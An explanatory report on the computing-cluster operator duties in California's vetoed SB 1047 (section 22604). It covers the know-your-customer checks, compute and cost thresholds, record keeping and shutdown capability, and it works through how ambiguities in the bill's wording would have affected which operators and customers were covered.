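# Duties of computing cluster operators in California's SB 1047 and other state bills

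## What was SB 1047, and why did it reach the operators of computing clusters?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. Both houses of the state legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of its duties would have fallen on the companies that build frontier models. Section 22604 added a smaller set for companies that rent out computing, because a customer might use it to build such a model. These companies would have had to identify the customer and the purpose of the computing, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut the customer's computing down. Because of the veto, no company has had to comply with section 22604 and no court has interpreted it, so its effects can only be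 inferred from the text.

### Training, computing power and the cloud

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on one example after another, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights to bring the next output a little closer. The number of examples is very large. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-4, but warns that the leak might not be reliable. A developer can also train a finished model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning and needs far less computing.

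All this nudging is arithmetic, and a training run is usually measured by counting the operations. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures how much computing went into a model, while FLOP per second measures how fast the hardware works, like the distance and speed of a car. SB 1047 used total FLOP, together with cost, to define the models it covered, and FLOP per second to define the hardware.

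Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, defended basing its duties on the number of computing operations (FLOP) used to train a model. His statement appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April. He argued that models' average performance rises predictably with training FLOP, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. He put the largest models of the day at about 10^25 FLOP and said safety tests suggested that they did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs. He therefore proposed to start the duties at ten times that amount. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same threshold for reports to the federal government. Opponents answered that a small model could be far more dangerous than a large one, and the governor later returned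 to this point in his veto.

No single chip can do that much arithmetic in a useful time, so developers connect thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), over a network fast enough for them all to work on one model. The connected chips form a computing cluster, and few organisations can afford a large one. The Senate committee's staff quoted a Washington Post report that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford University's natural-language research group had 68.

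Those who cannot buy a computing cluster can rent time on one from a cloud provider, which owns the data centers. The customer logs in over the internet, runs its own software and pays for what it uses. Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group that backed the bill, told the committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to this computing power. A provider can see how much capacity an account is using and can shut the account off. The provider does not need to know what the customer is computing, and in ordinary business it has little reason to ask.

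A know-your-customer duty requires a computing provider to establish who is renting a very large amount of capacity and for what purpose. The term comes from banking, where the law requires a bank to establish who a customer is before it opens an account, so that criminals cannot move money under false names.

### The bill's path through the legislature

Senator Wiener first proposed the idea in September 2023 as SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what its author means to do and invites comment before the full legislative text exists. The know-your-customer duty was there from the start. His office's release on SB 294, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, ends its outline of the framework with a proposal that would require commercial cloud companies to adopt know-your-customer policies for every offering large enough to train a frontier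 model. The release gives no reason for this requirement.

SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024, according to DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024). Some accounts give 8 February, probably because Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024) bears that date and says the bill was introduced "today".

| Date | Step |
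|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes SB 294, the intent bill |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 2 April 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee hears and passes the bill |
| 21 May 2024 | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 18 June 2024 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection hears it |
| 15 August 2024 | Wiener amends it after comments from industry |
| 28 August 2024 | Assembly passes it |
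| 29 August 2024 | Senate passes the amended version |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes it |

Published tallies of the last two votes differ slightly. Senator Wiener's office reported an Assembly vote of 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and a Senate vote of 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*; other published counts are 48–16 and 30–9. The legislature had until 30 November to override the veto and did not. Instead of signing the bill, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the successor bill that Wiener carried the following year.

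The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that they formally backed it and argued for it before the committees. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, also spoke in favour of it.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition with a coalition of trade associations that included TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Software and Information Industry Association. CalChamber (2024) agreed that AI should be safe but argued that the federal government was already addressing the matter. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill in stronger terms, telling the Senate committee that the dangers had "no basis in reality". The committee's staff disagreed, noting that the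 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The list of opponents grew from nine organisations in April to nineteen by June, and OpenAI later opposed the bill too.

### What developers would have had to do

Much of the dispute over SB 1047 concerned its requirements for developers. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers of the very large models it covered to take precautions before training began. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft and tampering, build in a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of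 damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. It would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the state's Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

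### The operators, and the reason for including them

Section 22604 takes up about one page of the enrolled text, compared with about five for the developers' duties. It would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster, but only when a customer used enough computing power to train one of the very large models. The operator would have had to know who the customer was, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep the records and give them to the Attorney General on request, and be able to stop the work. The operator would not have had to test a model or judge whether it was safe.

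The analyses by the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly privacy committee contain only one sentence arguing that the bill should cover operators, and it comes from Wiener. He told the Senate committee that know-your-customer policies at cloud companies would help to prevent "dangerous misuse of AI systems by malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". The committee's staff spent less than one of their 38 pages on the operators' duties. They listed the duties, explained when they would apply and quoted Wiener, but quoted no one else for or against them. They gave no example of a customer who had rented computing for such misuse and no estimate of what the checks would cost a provider. The same staff wrote about ten pages on the developers' duties, where they set out the industry's objections, rejected some of them and pressed Wiener to clarify vague terms.

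The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the operators' duties without arguing for them. Its staff argued forcefully for the bill as a whole, calling its requirements "not onerous" and the bare minimum that Californians should expect, but the requirements they defended were those on developers. They relied on the Senate committee's work for the background and saw no need to repeat it.

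None of the four findings at the head of the bill explains why the companies that supply computing power should have to question their customers. One is that AI might help to create weapons of mass destruction, and another is that academic researchers and startups should have access to computing power. Senator Wiener did not campaign on the duty either. His office's release launching SB 1047, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, mentions cloud companies only in connection with prices, which they were to publish and apply without discrimination. The enrolled text omits that pricing duty but keeps the know-your-customer duty, which hardly anyone had promoted.

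Wiener's sentence pairs a threat with a remedy but doesn't explain how the remedy addresses the threat. The following explanation is a reconstruction, not something the committees wrote down. A safety protocol protects the public only if the developer is willing to write one. A foreign government that rents through a shell company will not publish a protocol or report incidents to the Attorney General of California. But it still needs a cluster, and if it rents one, the provider can notice the scale of the computing and stop it. Because the market has so few large providers, a state could hope to reach much of the rented capacity by regulating them.

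The reasoning fits hostile states better than the other malicious actors Wiener's phrase covers. Section 22604 would have applied only to customers who used computing on a scale that cost more than $100 million, which the Senate committee's staff in April 2024 thought out of reach for "all but a handful of entities". A hostile state might be among them. A terrorist group or a lone criminal almost certainly would not, and would have had more to gain from stealing a model than from training one. A malicious actor who gets hold of a finished model can misuse it with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it, too little for section 22604 to have applied. The bill addressed the danger of theft through the developer's duty to secure its model's weights.

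## Which operators and which customers would have been covered?

Section 22604 would have applied only if a company operated a computing cluster above a fixed speed and a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the bill's term for a model above certain amounts of computing and cost. The bill does not specify which of a chip's several rated speeds counts, or over what period to add up a customer's use, so two careful operators could have reached different answers about the same machines and the same customer.

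### What counts as a computing cluster

The California Legislature defined a computing cluster as a set of machines suitable for training AI, connected by data-center networking of over 100 gigabits per second and with a "theoretical maximum" capacity of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. The wording follows President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The machines need only be "transitively" connected, so if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. They can be in different buildings and have different owners.

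The networking condition would have excluded few clusters. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, gives each of its current Rubin chips a network connection of about 1,800 gigabits per second in each direction. Coverage would have depended mainly on a cluster's computing speed, which is harder to assess.

A chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits. Developers have commonly trained models in BF16, which uses 16 bits per number, but the H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, runs twice as fast in FP8, which uses 8. NVIDIA's sparsity feature doubles the rated speed again when a network contains zeros in a regular pattern. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but the "sparse" rating counts them anyway, while the "dense" rating counts only the work the chip performs.

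NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's February 2023 datasheet, both figures assume sparsity, and the speeds without it are half as high. At the BF16 speed without sparsity, 989.5 trillion, it would take about 101,000 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second. The table shows the same calculation for the other ratings and for Rubin.

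| Chip | Number format | Operations per second, per chip | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | BF16, dense | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 |
| H100 | FP8, dense | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| H100 | FP8, sparse | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 |
| Rubin | BF16, dense | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
| Rubin | FP8, dense | 17.5 × 10^15 | 5,700 |
| Rubin | FP4, dense | 35 × 10^15 | 2,900 |
| Rubin | FP4, sparse | 50 × 10^15 | 2,000 |

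The bill's wording favours a fast rating for each chip, which means fewer chips would reach the threshold. "Theoretical maximum" points to the highest speed the hardware can reach, whatever format the customer uses. "Integer" brings in 8-bit whole-number arithmetic, which the H100 performs as fast as FP8. The bill also contains an instruction to construe it liberally. But there is a good argument that a multiplication the chip skips is not an operation, which would rule out the sparse ratings. The most defensible reading for the H100 is therefore the dense FP8 rating, which puts the threshold at about 50,500 chips. A cautious operator would still have planned for the sparse rating's threshold of 25,300, because a court might have disagreed.

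The choice of format could have decided whether SB 1047 covered some real clusters. Colossus 1, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) had just built, became the world's largest on 2 September 2024, four days after the legislature passed the bill. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that it had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s on that date. That is 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in dense BF16, one percent below the threshold, but nearly double the threshold in dense FP8.

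Chips have become much faster since then, while the threshold in the bill is a fixed number. Rubin can also train in FP4, a 4-bit format, so on the reading that requires 50,500 H100s, about 2,900 Rubin chips would be enough, filling 40 of NVIDIA's standard racks. NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 of these chips, so a cluster at the threshold would need about 7 megawatts. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the amounts of computing that define a covered model every year. It could not have revised the definition of a cluster, so each new generation of chips would have brought smaller facilities under the law until the legislature changed that definition.

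### How much computing a customer had to use

Even the operator of a very large cluster would have had duties under SB 1047 only when a customer used computing resources "that would be sufficient to train a covered model". Until 2027, a covered model would have been one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model on a somewhat smaller scale.

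A cluster at the threshold, running at its full rated speed, performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilization, a plausible figure for a large run, the same cluster takes 29 days.

But the bill sets no time limit, and almost any computer is sufficient if it runs for long enough. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s inside a much larger cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days, at 40% utilization in BF16. That is only a tenth of the chips needed for a cluster on the narrowest reading, but the speed threshold applies to the operator's whole cluster rather than to the customer's share.

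The bill's wording suggests that an operator should have assessed each reservation separately and in advance. It had to collect information from a "prospective customer", so it could not wait until metered use passed 10^26 operations. It also had to check a customer who "repeatedly" used sufficient resources before "each utilization", which suggests that reservations did not add up to a lifetime total. The workable test is therefore the number of chips reserved multiplied by the length of the reservation. At 40% of full speed, a one-year contract for 10,000 H100s would exceed the threshold, at about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a six-month contract would not. At full speed, four months would be enough, and the bill does not specify which speed to assume.

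Section 22604 does not count a customer's rentals from different operators together. A customer who split a reservation between two companies might have stayed below the threshold at both, and neither would have been able to see the total.

The duties would have applied regardless of what the customer did with the computing. A company that rents 50,000 chips to run a finished chatbot uses resources that would be sufficient for training, even if it trains nothing, so the operator would have had to check that company too. One of the operator's duties was to find out whether a customer intended to train a model.

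### The $100 million condition

Whether a training run meets the cost condition depends on the rental price of chips. At 40% utilization in BF16, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours (one H100-hour is one chip used for one hour), so it costs more than $100 million only if an H100 rents for more than about $1.42 an hour. The run would produce a covered model at $2 an hour, when it costs $140 million, but not at $1 an hour, when it costs $70 million.

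Training in a faster format or on a newer chip reduces the hours needed and raises the price at which the condition is met. The figures below all assume dense ratings and 40% utilization. The last column applies to fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations, where the condition is $10 million.

| Chip and format | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Hourly price above which training costs $100 million | Hourly price above which fine-tuning costs $10 million |
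|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 70 million | $1.42 | $0.48 |
| H100, FP8 | 35 million | $2.85 | $0.95 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 17 million | $5.76 | $1.92 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 4 million | $25.20 | $8.40 |

A developer training on Rubin chips in FP8 can pass 10^26 operations without meeting the $100 million cost condition, unless each chip rents for more than about $25 an hour. The cost condition then determines whether a model is covered. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated this in June 2024, noting that the state could adjust the computing threshold by regulation but not the $100 million, and that the legislature might have to act if dangerous models became cheaper than that. The bill's only automatic adjustment, for inflation from 2026, would normally have raised the dollar figure.

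An operator would also have had difficulty applying this condition. The cost is what the developer reasonably assesses it to be, using average market prices for cloud computing when training begins. An operator knows what it charges, but a large customer on a long contract may pay well below the market rate. The bill doesn't specify a price index or whether the average should cover all AI chips or only the type in use.

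### Whether fine-tuning lowers the trigger

Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If computing power "sufficient to train a covered model" included enough for such fine-tuning, an operator's duties would have begun at 30% of the operations and a tenth of the cost set for training a model from scratch.

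The bill's definition of a developer supports the lower trigger of 3 × 10^25 operations, because it treats fine-tuning above the thresholds as one way of performing the "initial training" of a covered model. The counterargument is that this much computing power is "sufficient" only for a customer who already has a covered model to work on, so the trigger for everyone else stays at 10^26. That is a fair reading of the word, but an operator would have had to ask the customer what model it had before applying it. In practice the lower number would probably have applied. Ten thousand H100s reach it in 88 days at 40% utilization in BF16.

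Even the lower trigger is far above the amount of fine-tuning that can change how a model behaves. The Assembly committee's staff cited OpenAI's statement that its models begin to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at 200,000 tokens. Based on the leaked figure for GPT-4's training data, that is about one part in 65 million.

### Companies and public bodies outside the duties

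A company that trains on its own cluster has no customer, so section 22604 would not have applied to it, however large the model. It would have had a developer's duties instead. For example, SpaceXAI could have trained its own models on Colossus 1 without checking anyone's identity, but it would have had a customer once it let another company use the machines. Epoch now lists Anthropic, a rival developer, as the user of that site. The bill does not define "customer", so it is unclear whether a subsidiary that trains on its parent company's cluster would be one.

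Public bodies would have been exempt as operators. The duties applied to a "person", which the bill defines as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization". A state university or a national laboratory, unlike a private university, could therefore have rented out a computing cluster without having to check its customers. The exemption would also have covered CalCompute, the public cluster that SB 1047 proposed to create, preferably within the University of California.

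The exemption did not extend to governments as customers, so a public agency or foreign state that rented from a private operator would have counted like any other customer. This fits Senator Wiener's concern about geopolitical adversaries, which are more likely to rent American computing than to provide it.

### Who operates a leased cluster?

The bill does not define "operates" either, and several companies often share the work of running one facility. Under Epoch AI's definition of a data center, the owner of the hardware and the operator of the facility may be different parties. In Abilene, Texas, for example, Crusoe built the site, Epoch lists Oracle as the owner, and OpenAI uses the computing power. According to Epoch, Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

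The difficulty is clearer when more companies are involved. For example, a landlord might supply a building with power and cooling, and a chip-cloud company might install GPUs there and keep them running. A larger cloud provider then rents those GPUs in bulk and resells access to its own customers, one of whom trains a frontier model.

The landlord was probably not an operator, although in ordinary speech it operates a data center. The duties to record a customer's access and to shut down that customer's resources make sense only for a company that controls who uses the machines. The landlord has no accounts for the people who log in, and it could cut the power only for everyone at once.

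The chip-cloud company is a much clearer case because it runs the machines, but its customer is the reseller. If it asked for the reseller's identity and business purpose, it would learn that a well-known cloud provider wanted to resell computing, but nothing about the company training the model. It might also have had to treat the reseller as a covered customer even if each of the reseller's own customers was too small to qualify.

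The reseller knows who the final customer is but may never touch the hardware. If its software assigns the machines and controls the log-ins, it arguably operates the cluster too, and nothing in the bill limits a cluster to one operator. This reading best serves the bill's purpose because it places the duty on the company that knows who the final customer is. It would also have required two companies to keep records on the same computing. If a court had rejected this reading, a customer could have avoided the checks by renting through an intermediary.

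Section 22604 might have applied to nobody if one tenant leased an entire cluster and administered the machines itself. The tenant might have counted as the operator but would have had no customer, while the owner of the chips would have had a customer but might not have counted as the operator. Whether any large lease works this way depends on contracts that the companies do not publish.

### How many clusters and models pass the thresholds now?

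Epoch AI's figures allow only a rough estimate of the number of clusters. The organization has retired its database of more than 500 GPU clusters and now tracks data-center sites. A site may contain several buildings, which may or may not share a network, so one site can hold more than one cluster as the bill defines the term.

Epoch AI measures each site in H100-equivalents, comparing chips by their dense 8-bit speed (*Largest AI Data Center*), so the threshold of 10^20 operations per second is about 50,500 H100-equivalents. At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's Abilene site at 764,000, or 15 times the threshold, and Meta's Los Lunas site at 134,000. Colossus 1 has had 200,000 since February 2025, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have each since been the largest in the world. Colossus 2 must also exceed the threshold,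 because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives it 946 megawatts, more than Abilene.

That makes at least seven sites. All of them should meet the threshold even in dense BF16 if their chips run half as fast in that format, as the H100 does, and if fast networking links enough of the machines at each site. The upper limit is much less certain. Epoch estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for some 400 clusters exactly at the threshold. The real number must be far lower, because the largest sites each hold many times the minimum. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* tracked 75 sites worldwide in August 2026. Several dozen clusters is a reasonable guess.

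For clusters smaller than the largest sites, coverage again depends on the number format. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists the chips in some well-known clusters, and the table converts them into operations per second using the H100's ratings. Those ratings also apply to CoreWeave's H200 chips, which have more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed.

| Cluster | Chips | BF16, dense | FP8, dense | FP8, sparse |
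|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Cortex | 66,000 H100-equivalents | 0.65 × 10^20 | 1.31 × 10^20 | 2.61 × 10^20 |
| One CoreWeave cluster | 42,000 H200 | 0.42 × 10^20 | 0.83 × 10^20 | 1.66 × 10^20 |
| One of a pair at Meta | 24,576 H100 | 0.24 × 10^20 | 0.49 × 10^20 | 0.97 × 10^20 |

CoreWeave rents chips to others, so whether it had any duties for that cluster would have depended on the number format used to measure computing power. Meta's cluster reaches about a quarter of the threshold in dense BF16, half in dense FP8, and just under the full threshold in sparse FP8. If a fast enough link had connected it to its twin, the two would have counted as a single cluster, which exceeds the threshold only in sparse FP8.

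The number of models above 10^26 operations has also grown since mid-2024, when there were none. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, the first such model in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by 2030. These projections don't translate directly into covered models. Epoch leaves out unannounced models and doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately, so it may miss some covered models. It also doesn't apply the $100 million condition, which would exclude some of the models it includes.

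Section 22604 would have covered far fewer customers than models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have large clusters of their own and can train models without being another operator's customer. OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest cases of covered customers, since they use sites owned by Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI. Those operators already know who their tenants are and what they do. The identity checks would have produced new information mainly about less familiar customers closer to the threshold, for whom the bill's unsettled questions about number format, time and price matter most.

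## What would an operator have had to do for each covered customer?

Section 22604 would have required operators to "implement written policies and procedures" for checking their customers, rather than requiring the checks directly. An operator that had a sound policy and trained its staff to follow it could therefore have argued that it complied even if one salesperson forgot to record a customer's telephone number. That argument would have failed if salespeople forgot every week. Developers would have had less room for this defense, because they would have had to carry out their safety protocols as written and make senior staff responsible for compliance.

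The wording on timing is awkward. The duties applied "when a customer utilizes" enough computing to train a covered model, but the operator had to get the information from a "prospective customer". The two phrases fit together when a new customer reserves a fixed number of chips for a fixed time. They don't fit a company that has rented 1,000 chips for a year and then asks for 50,000, because it is already a customer. They also don't fit a customer who pays by the hour, whose use can pass the threshold without a new order. An operator could have handled both cases by capping each account's chip-hours and lifting the cap only after making the checks.

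### Identity, purpose and payment

The operator had to obtain a covered customer's "basic identifying information and business purpose", including the customer's identity, the means and source of payment, and the email address and telephone details used to verify the identity. For an ordinary company, a registered name and number, a sentence about the project, bank details and a working phone line would probably have been enough. An operator could hardly sign a contract worth tens of millions of dollars without most of this. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi treats the section as standard know-your-customer practice and calls its requirements "not expensive".

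The bill's list of customer information leaves out the customer's owners, address and country. The bill doesn't define "identity", so a company's legal name might have satisfied that requirement. This is a serious gap, because a foreign government's shell company has a legal name, a bank account and a telephone, so it could have supplied every listed item truthfully. The word "including" makes the list a minimum, and a careful operator would have asked who owned the company, but a court would have had little basis for penalising an operator that didn't ask.

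"Source of payment" might have filled part of the gap. The bill's examples are a financial institution, a card or account number, customer and transaction identifiers, and a virtual currency wallet. These are all details of the payment itself, which suggests that the source is the account the money came from. One could argue for a wider reading, in which "source" must add something to "means", so the operator should also have found out whose money it was. That would have exposed a government behind a shell company if the customer told the truth.

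The bill is also unclear about whether an operator had to verify a new customer's details. The better reading is that it did, because the contact details had to be those "used to verify" the customer's identity. But the bill expressly required the operator to "validate" details only for a repeat customer. For a new customer, the operator had to "obtain" them, which, taken literally, would have let it accept a false name. Even if verification was required from the start, calling a number the customer supplied would prove very little, and the bill set no higher standard.

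The bill also does not specify how detailed a business purpose must be. "Machine learning research" is a purpose, but it applies to almost everyone who rents AI chips. An operator would have had reason to ask for more detail, because it would also have had to judge what the customer intended to train.

These duties would also have applied to work for the federal government. A developer could have set aside a requirement that strictly conflicted with a federal contract, but section 22604 has no such exception for the operator that rents to that developer. The operator would have had to rely on a general clause that makes the whole act give way to federal law.

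### Did the customer intend to train a covered model?

The operator then had to assess whether the customer intended to use the cluster to train a covered model. The bill prescribes no method or level of confidence for this. The least an operator could have done was ask the customer and write down the answer. Relying on the answer alone would have been risky if it was plainly implausible, for example if a company reserved 50,000 AI chips on a very fast network and claimed it wanted to host websites. An assessment requires some judgement, so the operator should at least have compared the answer with what it already knew, such as the size and length of the reservation, the stated purpose and the customer's earlier work.

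It would have been sensible for an operator to ask each customer whether it expected to train a model above the bill's computing and cost thresholds. The customer would have been the best source, because the cost condition rests on the developer's own estimate. A stricter operator might have requested a training plan, had an engineer estimate the number of operations and required a signed statement, but the bill's text does not require these steps.

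The operator would have had to assess what the customer intended at the time of the reservation. An honest assessment would not have become a breach if the customer later changed its plans. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) published a coalition letter to the Assembly complaining that operators would have to "predict" a customer's intentions, which is too strong a word for this duty.

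The letter also quotes wording about whether the customer intends to "deploy" a covered model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* uses the same word, but it was changed to "train" in the enrolled text. Under that wording, the correct assessment would have been that a company that only runs a finished model does not intend to train a covered model.

The operator's other duties were the same whether or not it concluded that the customer intended to train a covered model. It still had to keep records and be able to shut the customer down. The assessment would have been useful mainly to the Attorney General, because every developer had to send that office a redacted safety protocol before it began to train a covered model. If an operator's records listed a customer as intending to train one, and the Attorney General had no protocol from that customer, the state would have had a reason to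 investigate. But the Attorney General would first have had to ask the operator for its records.

### When did a repeat customer need new checks?

If a customer repeatedly used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to validate the original details and make a new assessment before "each utilization". The operator could have validated the details quickly, for example by looking the company up in the business register, calling its published number and confirming that the paying account still belonged to it.

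The bill does not define a utilization. The most natural unit is the reservation, because the operator can ask questions when the customer requests one. It is also the easiest unit to administer. But under that reading, a customer with a long contract would have faced only one set of checks. For example, a customer that reserved 50,000 H100s for a year and ran them in BF16 at 40% of full speed could have performed 10^26 operations about six times, enough to train six covered models after a single assessment.

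Counting each training run as a utilization would have served the assessment's purpose better, since a customer's intentions can differ between runs. But the operator would then have had to know when one run ended and another began, and it had no duty to look at the customer's work. Counting every log-in would have been absurd, because engineers log in many times a day.

Earlier versions of the bill required a yearly check, so an operator would have had to check a customer again during a three-year contract. A cautious operator could have checked yearly anyway and treated each extension or enlargement of a reservation as a new utilization. An operator that checked only once per contract would still have had a reasonable argument that it had complied.

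### Logs of who connected, and when

The operator would have had to keep the Internet Protocol (IP) addresses that the customer used to access or administer the cluster, with the date and time of each access or administrative action. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection and usually reveals its network and rough location. Cloud companies commonly keep such logs for security, so this duty would have changed little except how long some of them kept the data.

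On a large cluster, much of the access comes from software that starts jobs, copies data and looks for faults. Recording "each access" might therefore mean keeping millions of entries, and the bill didn't distinguish a person at a keyboard from an automatic connection. The requirement probably didn't cover the customer's own users. If the customer runs a chatbot on the cluster, millions of people may send it questions, but their IP addresses are not the customer's.

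The operator had to record when an administrator acted, but not what the administrator did. Its log might have shown that someone connected from an unfamiliar network at three in the morning without showing that they copied the model's weights. A customer could also have hidden its location with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through an address elsewhere.

### Which records could the Attorney General see?

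The operator had to keep "appropriate records of actions taken under this section" for seven years and provide them to the Attorney General on request. It is unclear whether these records were the customers' details or only evidence that the operator had done its checks.

In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the duty as keeping "the above records" and giving them to the state. The records they listed included the customer's identifying information and IP addresses. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says instead that the Attorney General would not have been entitled to the customer records themselves. thezvi likewise describes an operator showing, on request, that it is retaining the records.

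The narrower reading fits the bill's words better. The "actions taken" are the operator's own, and the bill's only example is the policies and procedures the operator put into effect. When the legislature wanted the Attorney General to see a developer's unredacted safety protocol, it named the document. However, the best evidence that an operator obtained a customer's name is usually a form with the name on it. The operator could have blacked out the name, but then the Attorney General could not have learned who was renting the largest clusters, which was the most useful information the records could provide. California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, so they might well have adopted the staff's wider reading.

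The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised privacy concerns about these records in March 2024 and criticised a "lack of clarity" about the role of state officials (EFF 2024). The final text left one of the privacy problems in place. It exempts developers' safety protocols and audit reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or competitor could not obtain them from the Attorney General, but it does not exempt operators' records. An operator that wanted to keep a customer's name confidential would have had to rely on the public records law's general exceptions.

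The bill doesn't specify when the seven years begin. In its section on whistleblowers, a seven-year period runs from the date of each document, and an operator could reasonably have counted the same way. Counting from the end of the customer's contract would have been safer. On the narrower reading of "actions taken", the seven years would not have applied to the IP logs, which the bill required the operator to "retain" without stating for how long.

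### The two meanings of "full shutdown"

Finally, the operator had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of resources that were training or operating models under the customer's control. SB 1047 defines "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives that a developer controls. (A derivative is a copy of a covered model, or a version with modifications too small to make it a new covered model.) This definition fits developers better than operators, because an operator shuts down machines, and the models on them may not be covered models.

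| | Developer's shutdown | Operator's shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of a covered model, and the developer's covered models and derivatives | Computing that trains or operates any model the customer controls |
| Where | Wherever the developer controls the model | On the operator's own machines |
| Conditions for using it | The developer must describe them in its safety protocol | None |
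| Disruption to critical infrastructure | The developer must take it into account | No instruction |

If a customer trained a covered model and ran a small translation model on the same cluster, the operator would have had to be able to stop both. It would not have had to stop a copy that the customer was running at another cloud company, even though the words "any resources" might seem to include one, because an operator cannot switch off a competitor's machines.

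A court could have applied the statutory definition more strictly and limited the operator's duty to covered models. The definition governs the whole chapter, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June summary mentioned only resources used to train a covered model. The operator would have gained little from this reading, because the simplest way to stop a covered model is to shut off everything in the customer's account.

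A plausible shutdown system would include a command that stops all of a customer's jobs and blocks its log-ins, on-call staff authorized to use it, and occasional tests. The bill doesn't specifically require any of these. It doesn't define "promptly" either, so an operator would have had to decide whether ten minutes or a day was fast enough. It also doesn't require the operator to delete anything, so the partly trained weights might still be in storage after a shutdown, and a customer with another copy could resume the training elsewhere.

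The largest gap in section 22604 is that it requires an operator to be able to shut down a customer's machines but never specifies when it must do so. Earlier wording referred to "an emergency", which at least suggested an occasion. Under the enrolled text, an operator could have watched a customer train a model the operator believed was dangerous and left the machines running without breaching this section. If the operator did stop them, it would have had no protection from a lawsuit by the customer. A prudent operator would have put a right to shut down into its contracts and listed when it would use that right.

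### Guidance and personal information

Subdivision (b) required operators to consider industry best practices and guidance from the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other reputable standard-setting organizations. Because operators only had to consider the guidance, one that read it, rejected it and recorded a sensible reason would probably have complied. thezvi similarly reads the matching clause for developers as making guidance relevant but not binding.

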